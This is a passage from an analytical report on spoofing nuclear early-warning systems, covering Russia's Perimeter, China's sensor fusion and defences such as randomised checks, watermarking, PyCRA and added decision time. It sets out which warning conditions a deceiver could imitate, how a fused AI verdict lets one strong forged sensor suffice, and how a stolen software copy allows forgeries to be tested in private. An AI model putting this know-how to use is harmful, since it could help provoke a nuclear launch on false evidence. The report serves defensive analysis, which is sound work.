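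A Soviet document from 1985 is better evidence than any of these recollections. Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained in it that officials had neglected a proposal for a fully automated retaliation system. Leaders would have activated the system in a crisis and told the enemy. Podvig published the passage in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). Perimeter entered service in January 1985, so Belyakov would have had little reason to complain if it was already fully automated. The document does not rule out a later change, but Podvig concludes that Perimeter never operated in a fully automated mode.

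The histories agree that people kept the final decision, but these sources are not fully independent of one another. The 2001 chapter acknowledges that there is almost no information about the Russian command system and relies on a handful of publications, two of them by Yarynich. Podvig cites both Yarynich and the 2001 book.

### Which conditions a third party could imitate

Perimeter's conditions form a corroboration rule, and a deceiver would find some of them much easier to satisfy than others.

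| Condition | How a third party might bring it about | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Advance authorisation | Fake an attack warning, or wait for a real crisis | Leaders have to issue it |
| Signs of nuclear explosions | Forge the sensors' messages, or set off a real nuclear weapon | Few events other than a nuclear explosion produce all the signs |
| Lost contact with the leaders | Cut or jam the links | There are many backup links |

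A third party cannot easily issue the authorisation but may be able to provoke it. Podvig notes that the threshold for the preliminary command is not prohibitively high, because the command does not launch anything. Russian leaders might therefore take this precaution in response to a false warning that would never persuade them to fire missiles.

The explosion sensors are much harder to spoof physically. An earthquake shakes the ground but gives off no flash or radiation. A large conventional explosion produces light, a pressure wave and some shaking, but no radioactivity. A deceiver could in theory add radioactive material, but would have to do so on a scale resembling a nuclear strike, perhaps at several places at once. As with satellites and radar, measuring different physical effects gives little protection against false data if all the sensors' messages pass through one link or computer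 that the deceiver controls.

Lost contact is unusual as evidence because it is an absence of signals, so a deceiver could produce it without forging any messages. In 1961 an overheated motor at one relay station cut all of SAC's lines to NORAD. The Soviet system had backup cables, radio and satellite links, so a deceiver would have to interrupt all of them at once.

The most serious weakness is that one event can satisfy two of the conditions. A nuclear explosion in central Moscow would set off the sensors and might also kill the leaders and destroy the General Staff's command post. The sensors would correctly detect the explosion but could not identify who caused it. A terrorist group or a third state with one nuclear weapon could therefore produce much of the evidence of an American first strike. One bomb would not be enough if the system requires signs of a massive strike, as Danilevich's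 description suggests, but public sources do not give the number of explosions required.

Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have treated a single explosion as an accident and chosen not to retaliate. In this scenario, though, the people most likely to show such restraint would be dead or out of reach, and the officers at the reserve post would have to judge the evidence without them. They could not telephone the General Staff, because losing contact with it is one of the conditions for their authority. The officers might still hear from missile bases or ordinary radio stations, but the published accounts do not say what other information they would have.

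The designers took accidents and disobedience seriously. According to Podvig, they wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. If a deceiver satisfied the conditions, however, the officers would have the authority to launch and would be using it because of false or misleading evidence.

### China's research on merging sensor data

The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China could use its infrared satellites and large radars to launch a counterstrike before an enemy's first warheads exploded. China therefore has the equipment for a two-sensor rule. Richter and Tom examined Chinese military writing and technical papers for signs that the country has adopted one and think it probably has not.

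Richter and Tom base their case partly on the high value Chinese authors put on speed. A 2020 military textbook treats rapid response as essential and hardly mentions false alarms. More recently, a research director in China's missile forces won praise for removing security measures that had slowed command and control. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, where the main worry was missing real threats, whereas American military analysts had different concerns. That review covered AI in general, so it is weak evidence about missile warning.

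The technical papers are more directly relevant. Researchers connected with a missile test site in Xinjiang tried to detect ballistic missiles faster and more automatically by merging data from several sensors. Other military researchers have used AI-assisted models to combine a missile's measured characteristics into one output. Several Chinese analysts expect AI to improve the data, help separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time.

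Chinese researchers study false alarms mostly as an engineering problem. Some have analysed what misleads infrared satellites. Three others proposed a method that combines several scans. Software of this kind predicts where a moving object should appear next and searches a small area there, called a gate. If a random false detection has a one in 100 chance of falling inside the gate, the chance of three in a row doing so is one in a million. But a deceiver's false missile would follow a believable path, so it could fall inside the gate every time.

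Richter and Tom say it is difficult to judge with high confidence whether China has a two-sensor requirement, and that merging data does not rule one out. They would take the possibility more seriously if they found that merged results were used only as advice to the people in charge, that separate programs assessed each type of sensor, or that Chinese leaders were discussing false alarms more, but they found few such signs.

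A government would probably keep such a rule secret, so the lack of published evidence is only a weak reason to think none exists. The fullest account of the American rule became public only through a Freedom of Information Act request. Published papers on sensor fusion describe what engineers can build, but commanders may use it differently or not at all.

There is better evidence that China does not want fully automated retaliation. In 2021 a writer in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against it. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned that keeping nuclear forces at higher readiness would make false alarms more likely. Richter and Tom read his warning as indirect criticism of China's own policy. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed that people should remain in control of decisions to use nuclear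 weapons.

The statement by Xi and Biden covers the decision to launch but not the warning on which that decision rests. A leader who ordered a launch after seeing a false warning from a computer would still meet its requirement for human control.

### How a merged verdict changes a deceiver's task

A single result fused from several sensors, as with early fusion in cars, doesn't show what each sensor contributed. Suppose the prior odds of an attack are 1 in 10,000, and the infrared and radar data are each 1,000 times more likely if there is an attack than if there is not. Software that treats the two as independent multiplies the odds by a million, to 100 to 1, and reports a 99 percent probability of attack.

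Now suppose the infrared signal is so clear that the software rates it ten million times more likely in an attack than otherwise. The radar detects nothing where a missile should be, which cuts the odds of an attack by a factor of ten. The odds again rise by a factor of a million, and the operator sees the same 99 percent. A two-sensor rule would confirm the attack in the first case but not in the second. With software that combines the odds, a deceiver who could produce a very strong infrared signal would not have to spoof the radar.

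Engineers can prevent this by limiting how much any one sensor can contribute. With a limit of 1,000, the probability in the second case would fall to about 1 percent. They could also show the operator each sensor's assessment beside the merged one. Richter and Tom suspect that operators may still prefer one confident assessment to comparing two when missiles appear to be on the way.

Merging data also helps detect deception. A simple rule may require only that infrared and radar report the same event. Software could check within seconds whether the rocket's flame burned long enough to produce the speed that radar measured, whether the launch point agrees with the path, and whether the noise in each signal looks natural. A crude forgery that passed the simple rule might fail several of these checks.

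Nobody has recorded a real attack for the software to learn from. Falcone and colleagues point out that developers will have to train it on simulations, which depend on intelligence about other countries' missiles. If that intelligence is wrong, the software may misjudge a real missile. Software trained mainly on Russian and Chinese missiles may also cope badly with a new North Korean one. A deceiver who knew how the simulations worked could make a forgery that resembled them more closely than a real attack would.

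A copy of the software would be even more useful. Suppose that only one forgery in 10,000 would fool it. A deceiver with a single blind attempt would almost certainly fail, but one with a copy could try 50,000 forgeries in private and have a 99 percent chance of finding one that worked. With a close imitation, the chance would fall to about 50 percent if half of the forgeries that fooled the imitation also fooled the real software.

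This calculation covers only the software. The deceiver would still have to get the forgery into the real sensors or network, and the developers might have changed the program since it was copied. Knowing a two-sensor rule also helps a deceiver, but a copy of the software lets them practise satisfying it and find out privately which mistakes matter.

Operators who see only the warning software's conclusion may struggle to catch spoofing, because they have to decide whether to trust the software instead of judging from raw data whether there is a missile. Falcone and colleagues describe a fictional sergeant at Buckley in 2028 who used to check each warning against the sensor's raw data. New software has made that data inaccessible, and he has less than two minutes to report.

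With experience, operators will tend to trust the software too much, because almost every day it will correctly report that there is no attack. A program that always reported "no attack" would have the same record, so operators can't infer from it how the software would respond to a real attack or a good forgery.

### Official positions on AI in nuclear warning

American policy allows AI to assist with warning but not to decide on a launch. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise goes further than the later statement with Xi because it also covers warning, which informs the decision. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions but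 keep AI subordinate to people. If operators see only a single verdict merged from several sensors, a person could be involved at every step and still be unable to check the evidence.

Russian officials have mentioned Perimeter publicly but have given few details. The commander of the missile forces said in 2011 that it was operational. In the summer of 2025, former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand during a public quarrel with President Trump. On 1 August Trump announced that, in response, he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev's remark was a threat and is not evidence that the system is automatic.

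Russia's published doctrine has also widened the range of warnings that could justify using nuclear weapons. A 2020 clause covered missile launches, and Podvig reports that in 2024 Russia added reliable data on a massive launch of "air and space attack means", which would include aircraft. Podvig thinks such statements may be partly intended to keep an attacker uncertain.

A two-sensor rule is harder to apply to cruise missiles and bombers. Richter and Tom explain that these weapons give off much less heat than a ballistic missile's rocket, so satellites have difficulty detecting them, and that they do not follow a predictable ballistic path. Many can also carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Richter and Tom think China wants to detect them mainly to shoot them down, not as grounds for a nuclear counterstrike. If Russia treats such a warning as grounds for nuclear use, it may have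 to rely largely on radar, and a deceiver might then need to fool only one type of sensor.

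## Fixed rules, randomised checks and human judgment compared

When several sensors report the same attack, a warning centre has three ways to decide whether to believe them. A fixed rule applies the same test every time. A randomised check leaves part of the test to chance, such as which radar site to telephone. A person can consider any evidence.

| | Fixed rule | Randomised check | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
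| What a deceiver must learn | The rule, once | The procedure, but nobody can learn the draw in advance | What the person expects and whom they trust |
| Channels a deceiver must control | Those the rule names | Nearly all that might come up, to be sure of success | Enough to persuade, sometimes only one |
| Speed | Seconds | Seconds for a data check, minutes for a telephone call | Usually minutes or more |
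| Consistency under pressure | High | Consistent procedure, varying test | Varies with training and with how others present the choice |
| Ability to seek evidence nobody planned for | None | None beyond the list of possible tests | Good, if there is time |

### What a fixed rule does well

A rule that officers wrote and tested in peacetime gives the same result in a crisis. Engineers can measure how often it confirms accidental errors, and investigators can work out afterwards why it confirmed a particular warning. The rule also stops an alarmed commander from treating one sensor's report as proof. In February 1942, British officers at first dismissed a radar plot of German warships as rescue aircraft. A standing order to send a fighter to look at every unexplained plot might have served them better than their judgment.

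How much a deceiver gains from knowing a fixed rule depends on the channels the rule names. The usual objection to fixed rules is that a deceiver has to learn the rule only once and can then prepare exactly the evidence needed to satisfy it. But that knowledge doesn't help if the rule requires a report from a radar the deceiver cannot spoof, sent over a link the deceiver cannot enter. A fixed rule that uses two well-protected channels is therefore better than a random choice among six weak ones.

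It is harder to account for evidence that the rule leaves out. A rule that compares infrared with radar will confirm an attack by five missiles as readily as one by 500, unless its designers thought to include the number of missiles.

### Checks that work even if the deceiver knows them

Cryptographers design their methods assuming that an enemy knows everything except the key. The same assumption suits warning systems, because the engineers who program a rule and the crews who train on it must know it. A rule with a 5 percent chance of leaking each year has only a 36 percent chance of staying secret for 20 years. If a check instead depends on a random number that a machine draws a second before using it, an enemy has almost no time to learn the number before it is used.

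Dynamic watermarking protects control systems with a randomised check. *An Online Detection Framework for Cyber Attacks on Automatic Generation Control* (2017) applies it to power stations. Each generator adds a small random change to its output. An attacker may know the probabilities behind these changes but not the actual values, which stay private to the generator. Readings forged without those values will lack the effects that the changes have on genuine meter readings. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) proves that a compromised sensor can then escape detection only if it distorts its readings by essentially nothing on average.

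Researchers first proposed watermarking to catch replayed recordings like the ones Stuxnet fed to the control room at Natanz. If the plant had made small random changes to its valve settings, the recorded pressures would not have responded. But Stuxnet ran inside the controller, so the changes would have had to come from a device it had not infected. *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) reports that researchers have tried watermarking on a laboratory transport system and a real self-driving car. Watermarking detects an attack but does not repair the data.

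Secrecy still helps because it slows an attacker's preparation. Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids*, note that the hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 first spent months gathering details. They also describe defences that hide changes to the grid's settings, since an attacker who notices a change will study the new settings before attacking. But hiding the changes leaves the operator fewer to choose from, and some attacks will escape detection. Secrecy is most useful for facts that a deceiver could exploit at once, such as which radar is out of service tonight.

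Secrecy also has a disadvantage for the defender. American GPS satellites carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions, but the government encrypts their reports, and the military relies on a small number of expensive ground stations to receive them. Nuño and Standley want the data made public so that ordinary telephones could receive it and other governments could check it. In a crisis between India and Pakistan, for example, the data might show that a solar storm, not a nuclear explosion, had caused a power cut.

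More receivers would give more people a chance to contradict a false report. Public data need not be easier to forge, because a satellite could attach a digital signature that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

### Drawing channels at random

Suppose a deceiver controls four of six channels and the defender has time to consult two. If a fixed rule always has the defender consult the same two, and the deceiver controls both, the defender never reaches an uncompromised channel. If the defender draws two at random, the chance that the deceiver controls both is 4/6 × 3/5, or 40 percent, so the defender reaches at least one uncompromised channel 60 percent of the time. The deceiver may know the procedure and the odds but still can't predict the draw. A die or a computer can make the draw, so it doesn't require a person.

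The table shows what happens if the defender consults more channels. The last column assumes that each channel independently detects 95 percent of real attacks.

| Channels drawn at random | Chance of reaching an honest channel | Chance that every channel drawn detects a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 95% |
| 2 | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 80% | 86% |
| 4 | 93% | 81% |
| 5 | 100% | 77% |
| 6 | 100% | 74% |

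Consulting all six sensors always reaches an honest channel, but it takes the longest. If all six must agree, one silent sensor blocks confirmation, and about a quarter of real attacks would go unconfirmed. Requiring any five of the six would be a better compromise. It would confirm 97 percent of real attacks, and a deceiver with four channels could not satisfy it. But the rule relies on the deceiver controlling no more than four, and silencing two sensors would still hide an attack.

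All these figures hold only if an honest channel would always reveal the fake. A radar that does not cover the supposed missile's path cannot reveal it, nor can a crew whose own screens show the false attack. If each honest channel had only an even chance of exposing the fake, drawing two channels would expose it 32 percent of the time instead of 60 percent. Someone also has to treat the lack of a detection by an honest sensor as evidence against the attack rather than as a sensor fault.

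Random checks protect best against a deceiver who has to pass many of them. An intruder who must fool a power grid's operators through ten independent checks, with a 40 percent chance of passing each, will succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. Random checks give much less protection against a fake nuclear attack, which may have to pass only one. At the same odds, it would have a 40 percent chance of starting a nuclear war.

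Choosing checks at random makes sense only when there isn't time to do them all. A computer can read six data feeds at once, so ignoring four of them would discard evidence. But a crew may have time to telephone only two radar sites and ask them to read out their raw measurements, so it makes sense to choose those sites at random. Lakshminarayana and colleagues describe a similar method for power grids, in which the control centre keeps changing which meters it uses.

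Randomisation also costs less than extra equipment. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues compared defences for sensors and placed randomisation in their lowest category for cost and upkeep, and redundant sensors in their highest.

### Sensors that test their own echoes

An active sensor, such as a radar or lidar, sends out a signal and measures what comes back. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) presents PyCRA, a check in which the sensor stops transmitting at random moments. A real object then returns nothing, so any signal that still arrives must come from somewhere else. A clever attacker will stop too, but no transmitter can switch off instantly, and the sensor can detect what remains of the false signal.

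The idea was tested on a magnetic sensor that measures the speed of a car's wheel. More than 30 experiments used a second coil to try to make the sensor report the wrong speed. When the sensor took 10,000 readings a second, it could reliably detect attackers who needed 500 to 700 microseconds to switch off. At 30,000 readings a second, it could reliably detect those who needed only 100 to 200 microseconds. Commercially available coils strong enough for the attack took much longer than that to switch off.

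The attacker also has to notice when the silence ends. PyCRA resumes transmitting at reduced strength, which makes the change harder to distinguish from background noise. At half the strength, the attacker needs four times as long to be equally sure that the signal has returned. An attacker who guesses too early transmits during the silence and reveals the attack. If the chance of this mistake is 1 percent in each test, the sensor will catch at least 63 percent of attackers within 100 tests.

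Shoukry and colleagues expect the method to work for radar, although they tested it only on wheel sensors and electronic tag readers. A warning radar could pause its transmissions briefly many times during the minutes it tracks a missile. The pauses would expose a transmitter that sends false echoes on its own schedule, but probably not a decoy that answers each radar pulse, because the decoy would stop transmitting when the radar did.

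Infrared satellites only receive signals, so they cannot test an echo. Protecting the radar would still be worthwhile, because a false infrared launch cannot satisfy a two-sensor rule by itself. PyCRA does not protect against false data injection, since it assumes the attacker has no access to the sensor's hardware or software.

An attacker can flood a lidar with so many false pulses that real objects disappear, even if the lidar varies the timing of its own pulses. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that existing kinds of pulse randomisation cannot reliably prevent such attacks from hiding objects, including pedestrians.

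*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) adds a second random feature. Its lidar is designed to send pulses in pairs, with a random gap between the two and a random ratio between their strengths. Distance weakens both real pulses equally, so their ratio stays the same. Among many false pulses, some pairs will have nearly the right gap by chance, but far fewer will also have the right ratio.

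In a test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the attack made every measurement fail without this defence, but 73 percent succeeded with it. Nonaka and colleagues scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the strength test to the recordings afterwards, so the lidar was not yet doing the checking itself. They worked indoors, tried only the flooding attack, and acknowledge that stopping an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require a different defence.

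### Grids that change their settings

To pass a power grid's consistency test, false readings must match the current properties of its lines. Operators can change some of those properties with devices attached to the lines. In the earlier three-meter example, the third reading was x + y, so an attacker who added 4 to the first reading also added 4 to the third. If the operator alters the grid so that the third meter reads ¾x + y, the matching change to the third reading is only 3, and adding 4 leaves a mismatch of 1.

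The first designs of this kind made the changes at random. Lakshminarayana and colleagues point out that these designs could not guarantee a detection rate, and that nobody had measured how they affected grid operation. Later designs calculated the best change for each set of conditions. But if the calculation gives similar answers whenever conditions are similar, an attacker can learn those answers.

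In *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, Xiao and Weng (2026) combined the two approaches. Their software generates five good plans for the current conditions, and the operator can choose one at random. They tested it on a computer model of a grid with 118 buses. Against attackers who knew only the old settings, the plans detected 98.5 percent of attacks, compared with 78 to 96 percent for six other methods. The plans added an average of $1,700 an hour to generation costs, while the other methods added $5,300 to $15,700.

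Xiao and Weng then let the attacker learn from past readings. Whichever method the grid used, it detected fewer attacks as the attacker got more readings. Detection fell fastest with a standard method that always calculates a single plan, and more slowly when the grid always used the best of the five new plans. Once the attacker had a lot of data, detection was highest when the grid chose among the five at random, which worked because all five were good.

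*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) notes that changes to a grid's settings that detect more attacks generally cost more. To rule out undetectable attacks, a grid needs at least twice as many lines and twice as many meters as it has state values, and according to Lakshminarayana and colleagues, most grids don't have that many. Operators also have to keep changing the settings, though every few hours may be enough because attackers need time to learn the new ones.

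Xiao and Weng's detection rate came with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. On a power grid, a false alarm means an engineer rechecks the data. In missile warning, a test that wrongly rejected 5 percent of genuine reports would delay the warning for one real attack in 20.

Missile warning also has no equivalent of a line setting, because operators cannot change gravity. They could instead vary the routes messages take or when a radar checks part of the sky. This would work better against an intruder who prepared the forgery months earlier than against one inside the correlation centre who can see each change as it happens.

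### Unpredictable judgment is not the same as good judgment

An officer who settled every alarm by tossing a coin would be impossible to predict but would dismiss half of all real attacks. The alarms the officer accepted would be no more likely to be real than the ones the officer rejected. An officer who always calls the radar crew on a separate line is easy to predict but much more useful, provided the deceiver does not control the line or the crew's screens.

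People are valuable mainly because they can look for evidence that isn't on a predefined list of checks. Petrov noticed that the warning showed far fewer than the hundreds of missiles he expected in a real attack. Someone who suspects a fake can telephone a relative near the supposed launch site or look for reports from amateur astronomers, and a deceiver who planned the operation months earlier may not have prepared for either.

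However, deceivers have often guessed correctly what their victims would look for. Surprise followed in 93 percent of the wartime cases with deception, although those cases were not a fair sample. Training can also make people easier to predict. Nuño and Standley describe American nuclear exercises that planners script months in advance. The exercises usually follow the same pattern, with political tension rising, the alert level going up and extra staff arriving before any missiles appear. A deceiver who knew the pattern could present a false attack in that order.

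Nuño and Standley want commanders to run unannounced exercises in which a team playing the enemy combines false information, cyberattacks and a surprise strike. Choosing the scenarios at random would make it harder for crews to learn to expect a particular one, without making them judge each warning less carefully. The exercises would have to run on separate equipment, because in 1979 test data appeared on NORAD's live screens as a Soviet missile attack.

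### Experiments on people and automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Falcone and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was especially common in the military, because of training and trust in the organisation. But an experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy were less susceptible than the general public and more realistic about AI. The paper describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The result suggests that training can help, though students at the academy may differ from the public in other ways.

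An earlier experiment by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, published in 2024, covered 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course on AI might therefore make a warning crew worse at questioning it.

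The effort of disagreeing also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes if correcting them took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. A warning officer who can accept the computer's assessment with one click, but must make three telephone calls to dispute it, is in a similar position. Requiring the same number of steps for both would be an easy improvement.

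These experiments measure whether people notice a machine's mistakes. Research on lying is closer to the problem of spotting a deliberate forgery, but its results are not encouraging. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which 24,483 people judged whether others were telling the truth. The judges were right 54 percent of the time, recognising 61 percent of true statements and 47 percent of lies. If a crew judged warnings no better than this, a warning with an even chance of being real would still have only a 54 percent chance after the crew accepted it. Crews with sensor data should do better than people who have only a speaker's face and words, but no published experiment shows how much better.

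The president's decision is harder to study. Between September and December 2021, Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt put Princeton students and Washington policy professionals through a nuclear crisis in virtual reality, and published the transcripts in 2025 as *Nuclear Biscuit*. In the scenario, as IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World* describes it, warning systems report missiles heading for the United States. The participant, as president, has 15 minutes to choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 million and 45 million people. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide as rationally as American policy assumes.

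How advisers present the options also affects the decision. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that many people choose not to launch when that option is listed, but most choose some form of retaliation when it is missing, even if they are deeply uneasy about it. Scientific American describes a survey by Slovic and Post about a nuclear strike on Iran, in which answers also changed considerably with how the researchers presented the choices. A deceiver could benefit from a briefing that offers the president only different sizes of attack, and adding "wait for more evidence" as an option would have no drawback.

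### Checks that can only withhold confirmation

The three methods are safest when combined so that each can stop a warning from counting as confirmed but none can order a launch. The American two-sensor rule already works this way. A randomised check could come after the rule, and a crew could then look for contradictions. If a deceiver can satisfy the rule, has a 40 percent chance of passing the random check and then has a 70 percent chance of fooling the crew, the overall chance of success is 28 percent.

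That figure is probably too low. A crew that knows the warning has passed two checks will be more inclined to believe it, so the chances are not independent. Crews could make their first assessment without knowing the results of the other checks, but this might be hard to arrange in a few minutes.

Each additional check also holds up warnings of some real attacks. If the rule confirms 90 percent of these warnings, the random check passes 95 percent and the crew accepts 90 percent, only 77 percent pass all three checks. More checks also give a deceiver who wants to hide an attack more chances to interfere. An unconfirmed warning should therefore start an investigation and perhaps some protective steps, such as moving the President to safety. Those steps should be as inconspicuous as possible, since an adversary might mistake them for preparations to attack.

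Crews may ask for the power to confirm an attack when the rule does not. This would help if an enemy had silenced a sensor, but it would also let a deceiver bypass the rule by persuading the crew. Letting the crew alert senior commanders without changing the status of the warning would be safer. Even so, a country that keeps its checks strict has to be able to survive real attacks that the checks fail to confirm in time.

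### More time to decide

A spoofed missile attack causes no explosions. If leaders can wait until after the expected time of impact, they can check whether any occurred, and that evidence is very hard to fake. In the earlier example, the probability of a real attack fell from 48 percent to less than 1 percent when one sensor outside the deceiver's control detected nothing. Reaching people by telephone in several cities that should have been destroyed by then would be at least as convincing.

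Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer argue that no plausible improvement in computer security would let leaders ignore the risk of a faked warning, and that more time may be the only way to compensate for that risk. Their study group debated "decide under attack", a delayed launch order that can be cancelled. Falcone and colleagues also favour this option. In the group's example, retaliation would begin after ten hours, perhaps only if someone had confirmed the attack and identified the attacker.

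Members of the group who opposed the idea feared that a president would find it easier to order a nuclear strike that was not due to happen for ten hours. An attempt to cancel the order might fail for technical reasons, and news of the order might leak and provoke another country to strike first. If the president died, nobody could adjust the response to the actual size of the attack, and it might be unclear who had the legal authority to do so. These are serious objections to issuing the order in advance, but most do not apply to waiting.

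Waiting requires forces and leaders that can survive an attack. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive a first strike in their silos, and submarines at sea would also survive. Command posts and communication links are more vulnerable. A president who doubted that an order could still get through after the first explosions would have a strong reason not to wait, so protecting those links would also reduce the danger from a faked attack.

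Extra time helps a person more than it helps a fixed rule. A computer can compare infrared and radar tracks in seconds and gains little from another hour with the same data. In that hour, a crew can call observatories, check the network for intruders and ask the supposed attacker what is happening. A deceiver would then have to keep the false attack consistent with everything the crew found.
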